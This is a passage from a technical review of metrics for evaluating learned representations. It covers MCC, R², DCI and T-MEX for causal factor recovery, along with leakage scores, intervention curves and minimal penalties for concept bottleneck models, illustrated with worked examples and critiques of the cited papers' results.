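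For DCI, they prove that a missing factor has no effect on disentanglement (DCI-D) or completeness. No unit helps to predict the factor, so its importance is zero, it disappears from the weighted averages, and only informativeness falls. However, one of their plots shows DCI-D declining as factors are removed. The probe may be the cause, because some tree-based methods divide a fixed total of importance among the units even when none of them helps to predict the factor.

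Dropping a factor is harmless if the others determine it, as temperature determines resistance in the circuit described earlier. R² and DCI-D handled a case like this correctly in the tests, because the probe could compute the missing factor from the one that determined it. Both metrics failed when the missing factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric can detect this kind of redundancy. The probe seems to be what limits R², since a probe that learned to multiply current by resistance would predict the voltage perfectly.

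Extra units cause more trouble than missing ones, because they are normal in practice. Nobody knows how many factors a pretrained network has learned, and its layers may have thousands of units. Plain copies of existing units did no harm in the tests, but other kinds of extra units did:

- **Several units per factor:** When the encoder spread each factor over two units, such as a sine and a cosine, MCC was about 0.85. With ten units per factor it was about 0.65. The factors were fully recoverable in both cases, but MCC credits only one unit per factor. DCI-D stayed near 1.
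- **Linear mixtures:** When every unit mixed several factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. The encoder was just as entangled as before.
- **Nonlinear additions:** When the extra units were nonlinear functions of several factors, R² collapsed, although the original units still held every factor.

### How well does pure noise score?

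Chen and colleagues handle extra units by selecting those that match the factors best and computing MCC on them alone. This ignores useless units, but with a large enough pool some units will match by chance. Over n samples, the correlation between a factor and a random unit has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. Joshi and colleagues derive this as an approximate lower limit on the MCC of a noise encoder with many more units than factors. From their experiments, they conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n exceeds roughly 0.1.

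The paper's own formula doesn't support a rule based only on m/n, the ratio of units to samples. The paper mentions a language model with 4,096 units and a few hundred samples. With 300 samples, m/n is 13.7 and the formula gives 0.24. With ten units and 20 samples, m/n is only 0.5, but the formula gives 0.48. When m/n is 0.1, the formula gives 0.21 for ten units and 100 samples but 0.04 for 1,000 units and 10,000 samples. The value depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of units, which enters only through its logarithm. An evaluator would need about 1,700 samples to bring the value for 4,096 units below 0.1.

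The experimental scores are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of about 0.83 for pure noise at m/n = 0.5 and list it next to a theoretical value of 0.48, which corresponds to ten units and 20 samples. But with 20 samples, the correlation between two unrelated normal variables exceeds 0.8 in absolute value only about twice in 100,000 tries, so an average of 0.83 can't have come from that setting. They attribute the gap to the formula being loose at small sizes, but that doesn't explain so large a difference. To find the score of noise, an evaluator should measure it with the same number of units, factors and samples as in the real test.

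R² stayed close to 0 for noise in every setting tested, because a chance relationship in the training examples does not persist in new ones. But when the encoder is nonlinear, R² needs about 500 samples for a reliable estimate, whereas MCC usually stabilised by 100. DCI-D also needed about 500, and it gave noise moderately high scores when there were few samples per unit.

### T-MEX: testing what each unit depends on

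In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of MCC and R² with causally related factors. In their three-factor counterexample to MCC, one unit is a rescaled copy of z₁, and the other two are different mixtures of z₂ and z₃. They state that the MCC is 1 despite the mixing.

The MCC can be close to 1 even when the model has mixed two correlated factors. Suppose the mixtures have the weights 1 and 0.5 as before, and z₁ is uncorrelated with the other factors. The MCC is then (1 + 2 × 0.894)/3 = 0.930 when z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated, and it rises to 0.993 when their correlation is 0.9, which most readers would take as proof of near-perfect recovery. It reaches 1 only in the limit where z₂ and z₃ are perfectly correlated, and only if the weights do not cancel.

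One objection to R² is that a single unit can predict a factor well without representing it separately from its cause. Suppose z₁ has a variance of 1 and causes z₂, with z₂ = z₁ + e and independent noise e of variance 0.25. A unit that contains only z₁ then has an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8 for z₂.

To compute the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score (T-MEX), the evaluator first writes a table of ones and zeros that specifies which factors each unit should depend on. For every unit and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are still related once the values of all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of cells in which the test result differs from the table, so 0 is the best score.

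For the units z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, the table would list only one factor for each. But the first unit also changes when z₁ is fixed and z₂ changes, so the test should find a dependence that isn't in the table. The same is true of the second unit when z₂ is fixed and z₁ changes, so T-MEX is 2. This holds at any correlation between z₁ and z₂ below 1, but the test needs more data as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of z₂ remains once z₁ is known.

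Yao and colleagues tried this on a simulation with three hidden factors, in which a unit was supposed to represent z₁ alone. They compared a fully trained encoder, one trained for only 51 steps, and a copy of the fully trained encoder corrupted by adding 0.2z₂ − 0.1z₃ to its output. They averaged the results over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
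|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

T-MEX correctly ranks the fully trained encoder above the corrupted one, whereas R² alone could suggest that the fully trained encoder had mixed in a lot of z₂ and z₃ and that the corrupted one was cleaner. The researchers then used each unit to correct for a common cause when estimating the effect of one variable on another. They report that T-MEX tracked the error of the estimate and R² did not.

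A larger experiment used real videos of ants, recorded to find out whether a chemical exposure changes how often they groom each other. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models to detect grooming and kept only those with an accuracy above 80%. Effect estimates from models with a T-MEX of 0 were closer to the truth than those from models with a T-MEX of 1, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0047). This is better evidence that the score is useful because it uses real data and many models, though it covers only one task.

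T-MEX counts even a tiny dependence as a full mismatch if there is enough data to detect it, which is why the corrupted encoder scores worse than the barely trained one. The score also depends on the size of the table. At the usual significance level of 5%, a test wrongly finds a dependence in up to one case in 20. The table for the simulation has two zeros, so a perfect encoder would average up to 0.1 mismatches, close to the 0.12 observed. With ten factors and ten units there are 90 zeros, and the average could reach 4.5. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests when all the tests use the same dataset.

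A T-MEX score of 0 doesn't mean that a unit is fit for every purpose, because T-MEX accepts any invertible function of the right factor. According to Yao and colleagues, such a function is enough when the analyst only needs to correct for the factor, but not when the factor is the outcome itself. For example, if a unit outputs the cube of the outcome, the estimated effect will be on the wrong scale.

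### Reporting a recovery score

A score means little unless we know which changes the method is supposed to allow. The table shows why, using Chen and colleagues' results on CausalVerse, averaged over three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the true factors | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.577 | 0.913 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.432 | 0.973 |
| Multiview | 0.400 | 0.845 |
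| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.256 | 0.322 |

Contrastive Learning has an R² of 0.973, so its units contain nearly all the information about the factors, but its MCC of 0.432 suggests that few units represent a single factor. This is consistent with the method's aim, because Contrastive Learning and Multiview are meant to recover only groups of factors. Sufficient Change is meant to recover single factors, so its MCC of 0.577 is a shortfall. However, the method assumes more distinct environments than the four views available, and its MCC improved when Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough of them. Mechanism Sparsity has low scores on both measures, so much of the information is missing or hard for the probe to extract.

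MCC alone could not separate these cases, so a paper should report it with R², and also with DCI-D or T-MEX if the paper claims that each unit represents one factor. The paper should also specify which version of each metric it used. For MCC, it should name the type of correlation, which should be Spearman for elementwise nonlinear recovery. For R² and DCI, it should describe the probe.

Each metric also needs a noise baseline. To compute it, the evaluator replaces the encoder's output with random numbers and reruns the whole procedure with the same number of units, factors and samples. If noise gets an MCC of 0.24, a trained encoder's MCC of 0.30 is weak evidence of recovery. Units should be selected the same way for the encoder and the noise, since choosing the best matches from a large pool raises both scores.

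Papers should also report the correlations between the true factors. If these are high and the data come from a simulator, the evaluator can generate a second test set in which the factors vary independently. If MCC is high on the first set but drops sharply on the second, the high score may have come from the correlations. The encoder may also do worse because it has never seen such combinations of factors, so R² on the second set is a useful check. If R² stays high while MCC falls, the representation still contains the information about the factors, but its individual units mix them.

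The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can hide a factor that the encoder has missed completely. With ten factors, nine perfect matches and one at zero give an MCC of 0.9, the same as ten matches at 0.9. The full correlation matrix distinguishes the two cases. Baumgartner and colleagues, who recovered the physical parameters of simulated springs and colliding balls, also plot the learned parameters against the true ones. The points fall on a single curve when the encoder has separated a factor from the others, and scatter into a cloud when it has mixed them.

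## Does a concept's representation carry information it should not?

A unit can agree with its concept's label on every image and still carry extra information. Suppose the car's encoder gives "red light" a score of 0.1 on an empty road, 0.2 when there is only a pedestrian, and 0.9 whenever there is a red light. The score is right every time with a threshold of 0.5, and its AUC is 1. But a label predictor that reads the score itself can distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, so it can stop the car for pedestrians using the "red light" unit alone.

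As before, treat red lights and pedestrians as independent fair coin flips. Knowing the true value of "red light" removes 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about stopping. Knowing the score removes all 0.811, because 0.1 always means driving on, and 0.2 and 0.9 always mean stopping. The score also carries information about pedestrians, which the true value does not. Half the time the score is 0.1 or 0.2, which settles whether there is a pedestrian. The other half it is 0.9, which leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, the score therefore removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty about pedestrians.

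Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage using the ground-truth value C_i of concept i, the concept's representation Ĉ_i, and the answer Y.

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
- **Interconcept leakage:** I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for some other concept j

The example has 0.5 bits of each. Both definitions compare the representation with the true concept, because real concepts are informative about one another. A bird with black wings often has a black tail, so a "black wings" score leaks only if it predicts the tail better than the true value of "black wings" would. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when the concept set is incomplete.

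Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, whose representations are continuous and often have many dimensions. Researchers use estimates or substitutes instead, and these can disagree about the same model.

### Impurity scores from probes

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores based on how well a probe performs, rather than on mutual information. They found four problems with disentanglement metrics such as DCI and MIG. These metrics require one number per concept, whereas some concept models use vectors. They can miss information hidden in small differences between continuous concept scores. Some need access to the process that generated the data. They also penalize any dependence between concepts, although the attributes in the bird dataset are strongly correlated.

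The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) starts from a purity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a small neural network that predicts the label of concept j from the representation of concept i. A second matrix uses the true value of concept i instead. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the matrices).

AUCs run from 0.5 (chance) to 1, so no difference exceeds 0.5 and the OIS lies between 0 and 1. In the driving example, suppose the "pedestrian" unit outputs a clean 0 or 1. The leaky "red light" score can predict "pedestrian" with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the true "red light" value. The other three entries agree, so the OIS is (2/2) × 0.375 = 0.375.

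The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) accounts for information spread over several units. A concept's niche contains the units whose absolute correlation with the concept's label exceeds a threshold. The NIS is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the concept from the units outside its niche, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the outside units are uninformative. The "red light" score correlates with "pedestrian" at only 0.07, so it falls outside the pedestrian niche at nearly every threshold, even though it helps to predict pedestrians.

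Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the scores on 3,000 artificial examples with five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each present concept got a random value between 0.95 and 1, and each absent one a random value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, they divided both ranges into 16 parts, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any one concept's value revealed which of the five were present.

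| Metric | Better if | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | Lower | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS | Lower | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG | Higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI-D | Higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |

An exact calculation would give the impure version a MIG of 0, because every unit determines every concept, so the best unit is no more informative than the second-best. The researchers suspect that the estimate of mutual information is inaccurate. For example, a histogram with bins 0.05 wide would put all 16 parts of a range into one bin.

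The OIS separates the two versions but misses most of the leak. The true concepts predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58. A probe that read the impure scores perfectly would therefore find a difference of 0.42 in 20 of the 25 entries, giving an OIS of about 0.75, more than three times the measured value. An appendix to *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* reports that the OIS is stable once the probe has at least 32 hidden units. But that test used CBMs trained on pictures of simple shapes, so it doesn't show that such a probe can read a finer code.

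The pure version does not score 0 either. Random errors in the entries cannot cancel because the OIS squares them, and a typical error of 0.023 per entry is enough to produce an OIS of 4.6%. Squaring also makes the OIS count missing information as impurity. If both of the car's units output random noise, the two diagonal entries fall from 1 to 0.5 and the OIS is 0.71, although the units leak nothing. The paper's finding that CBMs with small encoders are less pure is therefore also harder to interpret, because those encoders predicted their own concepts less accurately.

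The NIS has a different weakness. It involves no comparison with the true concept values, so correlated concepts raise it even when the representation is pure. This is probably why the pure version scores 66% instead of 50%.

A more realistic experiment supports both OIS and NIS. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on plain pictures of shapes and another on pictures whose background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On plain test pictures, the second model predicted the concepts about as well as the first but predicted the class much less accurately. Its OIS and NIS were clearly higher, which is consistent with its concept scores also encoding the background.

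### Leakage scores from mutual information

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for a concept with true value c_i and predicted value ĉ_i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

The "red light" score has a CTL of (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62. The clean "pedestrian" unit has a CTL of 0, so the average for the model is 0.31. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for two concepts is

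ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

In the example, the "red light" score has an entropy of 1.5 bits, the "pedestrian" unit has 1 bit, and they share 0.5 bits of information. The true concepts share none, so the ICL is 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41.

The ICL compares two predictions, whereas interconcept leakage as defined above concerns a prediction and another concept's label, so the ICL can rise without any leakage. For example, if two scores are both slightly higher for brighter photographs, they share information, which raises the ICL even if neither score contains information about the other concept.

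Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information without a probe, using the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method. The method treats each image as a point whose coordinates are the values of the two variables. For each point, it finds the distance to the third-nearest other point, then counts how many points lie within that distance on each variable separately. Lower counts give a higher estimate. If the variables are unrelated, many points are close on one variable but far away on the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero.

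Hard CBMs with independent training offer a simple check of leakage measures. Parisini and colleagues expect no leakage in these models, because the encoder never trains on the task labels and the label predictor receives only zeros and ones. CTL and ICL stayed close to 0 for them on every dataset, but their OIS values resembled those of clearly leaky models. The NIS was also high for hard models, and it tended to fall as leakage rose.

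*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) also reports similar impurity scores for hard and soft models. On the bird dataset, the OIS was 3.77% for a hard, independently trained CBM and 4.69% for a soft, jointly trained one. However, the soft model's OIS and NIS are identical, including error margins, to those of the artificial pure version from 2023, which may be a copying error. The hard model's scores are also doubtful, because removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised its OIS to 14.27%, even though its encoder never trains on the answers and so is not trained to make up for missing concepts. The paper also reports that its new training penalty lowers OIS and NIS, but this is weak evidence of less leakage if the OIS can rise this much without leakage.

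### Do the scores predict what happens when someone corrects the concepts?

Parisini and colleagues gave models the true value of every concept and measured how far their accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true values. They then compared the scores with this loss. Two CBMs for pictures of 3D shapes had perfect concept and task accuracy, but one lost no accuracy in this test and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL clearly separated the two models, but the OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to do so.

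They then trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets and correlated each score with the loss. The first three datasets are synthetic and come in versions whose concepts are strongly correlated and versions whose concepts are weakly correlated or uncorrelated. HAM10K contains images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak correlation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
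| dSprites, no correlation | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, no correlation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy, strong correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strong correlation | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strong correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL outperforms the OIS on all eight datasets, but the ICL correlates less strongly than the OIS on three of them, contrary to the paper's claim that both new scores do better on every dataset. CTL accounts for between 24% and 71% of the variance in the loss. Because the models differed only in λ, the weight of the concept loss, and in whether they used probabilities or logits, the correlations do not show that CTL would rank models with different architectures equally well.

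### Why models leak

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to trace leakage to four causes, one of which is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but only to a minimum above zero. With λ above about 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the task, or leakage rose again.

Leakage also occurs when a representation can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a logit can take any value, and logits leaked more than probabilities even under strong supervision. Alshami and colleagues, who use CTL in their benchmark, also found more leakage in soft representations than in hard ones.

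An incomplete concept set makes the encoder more likely to include information beyond the concepts in their representations, which is called leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, including 90 of the 112 bird attributes, leakage increased in 14 of 15 settings.

The remaining cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Suppose the answer is "yes" if exactly one of a red light and a pedestrian is present, and the label predictor can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. It cannot compute the answer from the true concept values. But the encoder can output 0 for both concepts when neither is present, 0.6 for both when both are present, and 1 for the present concept and 0.4 for the absent one when only one is present. Every concept prediction is then correct at a threshold of 0.5, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the scores add up to more than 1.3.

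In the experiments, leakage was higher in seven of nine settings where the label predictor was supposedly too simple. However, one of the three tasks is doubtful evidence. According to its formula in the appendix, the answer is "yes" when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2, which means that c₃ and at least one of the other two concepts are present. A linear predictor can compute this exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, so the reported ceiling of 68.7% for linear predictors must have a cause other than their simplicity.

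### Measuring the bottleneck as a whole

CTL examines one unit at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of units reveals. Suppose the car must also stop for barriers, which are unlabelled and present half the time. The encoder could store a random bit in the last digit of the "red light" score, and a second bit in the "pedestrian" score that matches the first exactly when there is a barrier. Each bit is random on its own, so CTL would not detect that comparing the two shows whether there is a barrier.

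Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring all the representations together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the information about the answer that the representations add once all the true concept values are known. It can be estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the representations, then subtracting the second classifier's cross-entropy loss from the first's. If the losses are 0.70 and 0.45, the estimated leakage is 0.25.

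Most tests of the leakage measure used synthetic concept scores with known amounts of extra information added. The estimates correctly fell as these amounts were reduced, but the choice of classifier mattered. XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, gave the most consistent results. Random forests often produced negative estimates and barely responded to changes in the true leakage. Mutual information cannot be negative, but the estimate can be if the second classifier overfits its additional inputs and has a higher loss than the first. A classifier's expected loss on new data is never lower than the true entropy, so each of the two entropy estimates tends to be too high, and the difference between them can be too high or too low.

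Simpler measures of leakage compare accuracies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor based on the true concepts. On clothing pictures with an incomplete concept set, that predictor's accuracy was 60% and a concept bottleneck model reached 91%, so leakage was 31 points. The measure can miss leakage when the concept set is complete, because the best predictor's accuracy is then usually 100% and no model can exceed it. Debole and colleagues train a linear classifier on the concepts that correlate least with the answer and check whether it does better with learned concept values than with true ones. They repeat the comparison as they add the other concepts one by one, then average the gaps.

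The table applies five measures to the driving example, assuming ideal probes and estimates. "Surplus accuracy" is the measure of Kalampalikis and colleagues.

| Encoder | OIS | CTL | ICL | I(y; ĉ \| c) | Surplus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky "red light", clean "pedestrian" | 0.375 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Leaky "red light" as the only concept | 0 | 0.62 | none | 0.5 bits | 0.25 |
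| The two concepts swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the two true concepts already determine the answer, so the last two measures are 0 despite the leak. In the second row, the OIS is 0 because "pedestrian" has no label that a probe could predict. The swapped encoder gets the worst possible OIS because each unit perfectly predicts the wrong concept. CTL does not detect the swap because it compares only amounts of information, and pedestrians are exactly as informative about stopping as red lights are.

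### Where the estimates go wrong

High-dimensional representations are hard to score because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models whose label predictor received 16 numbers per concept. They could not fairly subtract the value for a yes-or-no label from the value for a vector, so they compared the vectors' unadjusted values across models. Models whose vectors held more information about the answer had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relationship. Stronger supervision also increased the vectors' information about other concepts. CTL and ICL fell when the researchers computed them from the models' concept probabilities, which would have suggested less leakage. Evaluators should therefore measure the representation that the label predictor receives.

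The entropies in the ICL formula are a problem even when a concept is represented by a single number. If a score can take any value between 0 and 1, its entropy grows without limit as we measure it more finely. Suppose the encoder replaces the score of 0.9 with one of eight nearby values at random. This adds 1.5 bits of entropy to "red light" without adding information about anything, yet the ICL falls from 0.41 to 0.5/√3 = 0.29.

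*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the name ICL for a different formula. It subtracts the concepts' mutual information from the predictions' mutual information, then divides by the entropies of the predictions. Suppose two concepts have 1 bit of entropy each and share 0.53 bits, while their predictions have 2 bits each and share 0.8. The original ICL is 0, because 0.8/2 is less than 0.53. The newer version is (0.8 − 0.53)/2 = 0.13.

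Label errors can look like leakage. Suppose the "red light" unit is a perfect detector that outputs 0 or 1, but annotators mislabel a random 10% of images. The faulty labels contain 0.172 bits of information about stopping, compared with 0.311 for the detector, so the unit's CTL is 0.17 although it leaks nothing. CTL also depends on the number of possible answers. A leak of 0.5 bits gives a CTL of 0.62 when the task is to decide whether to stop, but only 0.07 when the task is to identify which of 200 equally common bird species is shown. CTL values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

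Labels also cannot be used to tell which part of the image a concept score came from. Raman and colleagues computed OIS and NIS for models whose concept scores an adversary could change by altering regions outside the concept's own. Neither metric separated these models from those that were harder to fool.

Finally, a model can bypass its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL for four architectures, using one training run each. CTL was 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such bypasses as leakage, but a score computed only from the concept representations cannot detect them.

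*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could detect such leakage. The evaluator shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images or match the answers, and retrains the model. If its predictions depend only on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. Higher accuracy shows that other information can reach the prediction, either through the concept scores or by bypassing them. The test requires no estimate of mutual information, but it measures how much an architecture can leak when its concepts are useless, which may be more than the original model leaks.

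## Does correcting a concept improve the model's answer?

If a passenger tells a self-driving car that the red light it detected is really a shop sign, the car should make a better decision. In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether correcting concepts improves a model's answers. They replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true ones, one after another, and measured the task error after each replacement. They took the true values from the dataset's labels, so they didn't need a human expert. A plot of task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts is called an intervention curve.

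On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical findings reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Correcting "swelling" can improve the answer even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as the two tend to occur together.

### Reading the curve

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is its average height. The three invented curves below show accuracy in percent for models with four concepts.

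| Concepts corrected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, random order | 60 | 62 | 66 | 78 | 90 | 70 |
| Model A, most uncertain concept first | 60 | 78 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 82 |
| Model B, any order | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model A improves from 60% to 90% with either order, but the areas differ by 12 points. Corrections don't change model B's answers, yet its area is larger than model A's with a random order because model B starts higher. An area is therefore hard to interpret without the starting point and the order.

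How a model is trained also affects its curve. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that independent training gave slightly worse results than joint or sequential training before any correction, but the best results once all ten findings were corrected. This makes sense because the label predictor learns from true concept values only in independent training. When they lowered λ, the weight of the concept loss, from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when they replaced the small network used as the label predictor with a linear one, although task and concept accuracy before correction were about the same. They could not explain this difference.

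Correcting a concept also requires choosing a number to put in. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor takes logits as input, and the logit for a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its logits over the training images, and an absent one to the 5th. This rule can fail for rare concepts. If 3% of the birds have a hooked beak and the encoder gives all of them higher logits than the other birds, the 95th percentile still falls on a bird without a hooked beak. Setting the concept to present then gives the label predictor a value typical of absence.

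Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object more generally, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, that the right replacement depends on the distribution of logits the encoder produces when the concept is present, which an ordinary CBM does not define. Feeding the label predictor probabilities instead of logits avoids the problem, since one can set the concept to 0 or 1. When Koh and colleagues tried this on a jointly trained bird model, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

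### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so it matters which concepts she checks. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares six rules for choosing, called intervention policies:

- **Random:** pick any concept.
- **Uncertainty:** pick the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5.
- **Contribution:** pick the concept with the largest product of its value and the gradient of the answer.
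- **Expected change:** pick the concept whose correction should change the predicted answer most.
- **Expected certainty:** pick the concept whose correction should make the answer most certain.
- **Largest error:** pick the concept furthest from its true value. This requires knowing the truth in advance, so it only serves as a reference.

The rules can pick different concepts even in the car example. If the model gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the uncertainty rule picks "pedestrian". But checking for pedestrians can only move the probability of stopping from 0.92 to 0.90 or 1, whereas checking the light could drop it to 0.20. The expected-change rule averages the change over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the distributions before and after the check are. It scores "red light"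 0.23 and "pedestrian" 0.02, so it picks "red light".

On the bird dataset, halving the task error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 with the uncertainty rule. The advantage shrinks when each correction covers a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and seven with the uncertainty rule. Koh and colleagues had also corrected bird attributes in groups, because a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than judging each possible colour separately. Papers that count "corrections" differently can therefore report very different curves for the same model.

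No rule was best in every case. On a dataset of skin images, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random choice was smaller. This rule has to run the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the 112 bird attributes. That costs little compared with an expert's time, but random choice can be the better option if the model is very large or labour is very cheap.

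### How leakage can spoil a correction

Suppose the car's only concept is the leaky "red light" score described earlier (0.1 for an empty road, 0.2 for a pedestrian alone, 0.9 for any red light). The car stops when the score is above 0.15 and always makes the right decision. If a passenger sees a pedestrian but no red light and corrects the score to 0, the car drives on. If the four combinations of lights and pedestrians are equally common, correcting the score on every image lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

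The main argument against leakage is that correcting a concept's value also overwrites any other information encoded in it, so the effect of the correction becomes unpredictable. Critics also object that leakage prevents people from following the model's reasoning. For example, before the correction, the passenger would have seen the car stop while it reported no red light.

Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which rewards a representation for predicting its concept but never penalises it for encoding other information. They measured how much the representations reveal about other properties of the image, beyond what the true concept values reveal. In one experiment, an ordinary CBM had to name an object's shape in computer-drawn scenes from the Shapes3D dataset. Its representations removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was neither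 a concept nor relevant to the task. In some of their other experiments, correcting many concepts in a CBM increased its error.

The minimal CBM addresses this problem by adding a penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the representation should be +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty is half the squared distance from that target. Two images with red lights and outputs of 2 and 4.5 get penalties of 0.5 and 1.125. The penalty is zero only if every image with a red light gets an output of exactly 3, in which case the output can't also encode information about pedestrians. The target also provides the value for a correction, so correcting the concept to "present" means setting the output to 3.

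How much accuracy the penalty removes depends on how much information the concepts contain about the answer. With the strongest penalty, answer accuracy on the bird dataset fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, while concept accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 95.8%. On Shapes3D, where the labelled concepts contain almost no information about shape, answer accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. With the weakest penalty, it stayed at 100%, although the measured leakage about wall and floor colour was only 2.5%. The representations must still have contained information about shape, which this measurement did not cover.

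In the correction tests, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty did best, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. All the models leaked little on a dataset of animal photographs, and their curves there were nearly identical.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that banning leakage makes models useless in practice. If the car's builders labelled only red lights, a model without leakage cannot exceed 75% accuracy. The alternative is to let the missing information through where corrections won't destroy it. If the car has an extra, unlabelled unit that happens to detect pedestrians, the passenger can overwrite "red light" without losing the information about the pedestrian.

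Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i that a correction changes and a residual part R_i that it does not. R denotes all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds everything the image X reveals about the answer Y beyond the true concepts C.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The correctable part of concept i is as informative about the answer as the true concept is, given the other concepts (marked −i).

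In the car example, a residual unit that detects pedestrians supplies the 0.5 bits about stopping that "red light" leaves open, so sufficiency holds. But the two sides of the localisation formula differ by 0.19 bits, even though this is the encoder we would want. Given the pedestrian unit, "red light" provides 0.5 bits, because the light determines whether the car should stop when the road is clear and makes no difference otherwise. The true concept on its own provides 0.311 bits. The idea behind localisation is sensible, but the formula fails when a concept and the missing information interact, as they do under an OR rule.

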